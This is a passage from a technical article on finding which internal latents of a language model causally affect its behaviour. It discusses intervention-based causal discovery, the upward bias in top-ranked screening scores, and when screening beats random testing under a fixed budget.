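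This removes the assumption that causes are correlated with their effects, but leaves a weaker one, which Mazaheri and colleagues call *intervention-immediacy faithfulness*. If a single arrow is the only route from one variable to another, changing the first must change the distribution of the second, whether or not the experimenter fixes other variables. The two coins violate this assumption, so the first step would not link either of them to the outcome.

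The weaker assumption fails much less often than strong faithfulness in random linear models. Its strong version requires only that every coefficient be at least λ in absolute value. With ten arrows, coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and λ = 0.01, about 10 percent of models violate this requirement. Strong faithfulness failed in about 90 percent of Uhler and colleagues' random graphs of similar size.

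The method also assumes no hidden common causes and no feedback loops, so it can't be used on thermostats. The interventions must completely override a variable's normal causes. For n variables, the method needs n single interventions and up to one joint intervention per pair, some of which set n − 1 variables at once. The maximum is 55 interventions for ten variables and about 2.2 trillion for OpenAI's pool. Even the first step would test every latent. The method is therefore better suited to working out how a few dozen candidates are connected than to searching a large pool.

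Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on simulated graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows. It made about four errors per graph when interventions shifted a variable by ten standard deviations. When paths cancelled, it recovered most of the structure, while two methods that rely on conditional independence made 15 to 19 errors. It had no clear advantage when the shifts were only one standard deviation.

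### Why the highest scores are too high

A researcher who tests many candidates and reports the best result will usually overstate its effect. Suppose 1,000 latents have no effect on a model's rate of misbehaviour, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest measurement will be about 16 points on average.

The problem remains when some effects are real. If the true effects also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest measurement will be about 23 points, but the latent behind it will have a true effect of only about 11. In general, when both true effects and errors follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variances τ² and σ², the expected true effect is:

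expected true effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Measuring the selected latents again on new prompts removes this bias, provided the researcher reports only the new result. Guo and colleagues used separate prompts for selection and measurement, while OpenAI used the same 44 prompts for both. The bias affects estimates of effect size more than the choice of latents, so a ranking can be useful even if its highest scores are far too high. The new prompts also have to come from the setting of interest, because measuring again does not correct for prompts that differ from those the model will receive in use.

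### When screening is the better use of a budget

A screen can miss nearly all the causes and still be the best way to find some. Suppose 2,100 of 2.1 million latents are real causes and a researcher can run only 1,000 tests. Random testing would find one cause on average. If causes are ten times as common among the screen's top 1,000 latents as in the whole pool, a ratio called the screen's *enrichment*, testing those would find ten. The screen would still drop the other 2,090 causes, or 99.5 percent.

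Screening finds more causes than random testing when:

enrichment > total budget / (total budget − cost of the screen)

If the screen takes as much computation as 200 of the 1,000 tests, an enrichment of 1.25 lets the remaining 800 tests find as many causes as all 1,000 would without the screen. Enrichment can exceed that even if most causes are masked. Suppose nine causes in ten are no more common near the top of the ranking than anywhere else, while the remaining tenth are 100 times as common there. The overall enrichment is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9.

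A small sample of rejects is enough to check this advantage, although it cannot rule out thousands of misses. If 10 of the 1,000 kept latents turn out to be causes and none of 1,000 random rejects does, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The hit rate is 1 percent for the kept latents and at most about 0.3 percent for the rejects, which suggests the kept latents are at least three times as likely to be causes. In some systems there may be no such advantage. In the Sudoku network that Rodrigues and Kang studied, ablating the most active latents did little more damage than ablating random ones.

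Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, offer a way to estimate how much a weak correlation rules out. They assume that the strength of an observed association limits the strength of the causal effect. An earlier condition from Zhang and Spirtes gives a simple version for linear models, in which ρ is the correlation, c the effect and k a positive constant:

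|ρ| ≥ k|c|

If k is 0.5, a candidate with a correlation below 0.05 has an effect below 0.1. A real effect that is exactly masked would violate the condition for any k. Soares and colleagues estimate a more flexible limit, with its uncertainty, from randomised experiments on similar problems, rather than assuming the limit is known in advance. Their method addresses a narrower question, whether hidden common causes distort the relationship between one treatment and one outcome. But the same idea could help with screening, using causal tests on randomly chosen rejected candidates as the experiments. Those tests would have to include some masked causes, or the estimated limit would be too optimistic.

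The best choice depends on the purpose of the search. Someone who wants a single latent that reliably changes a model's behaviour can work down the ranking and stop at the first success, so the missed causes don't matter. In the example, this takes about 100 tests on average, compared with about 1,000 when testing in random order.

Missed latents matter a great deal to someone who has to rule out every latent that could make a model dangerous, because a single miss would make the conclusion wrong. More tests at the top of the list would reveal little about the rest of the pool, and even if a random sample of 1,000 rejects contained no misses, the pool could still contain as many as 6,300. A better use of the budget is to cover every latent less precisely, with attribution and group interventions, and then test the latents for which those methods are least reliable.
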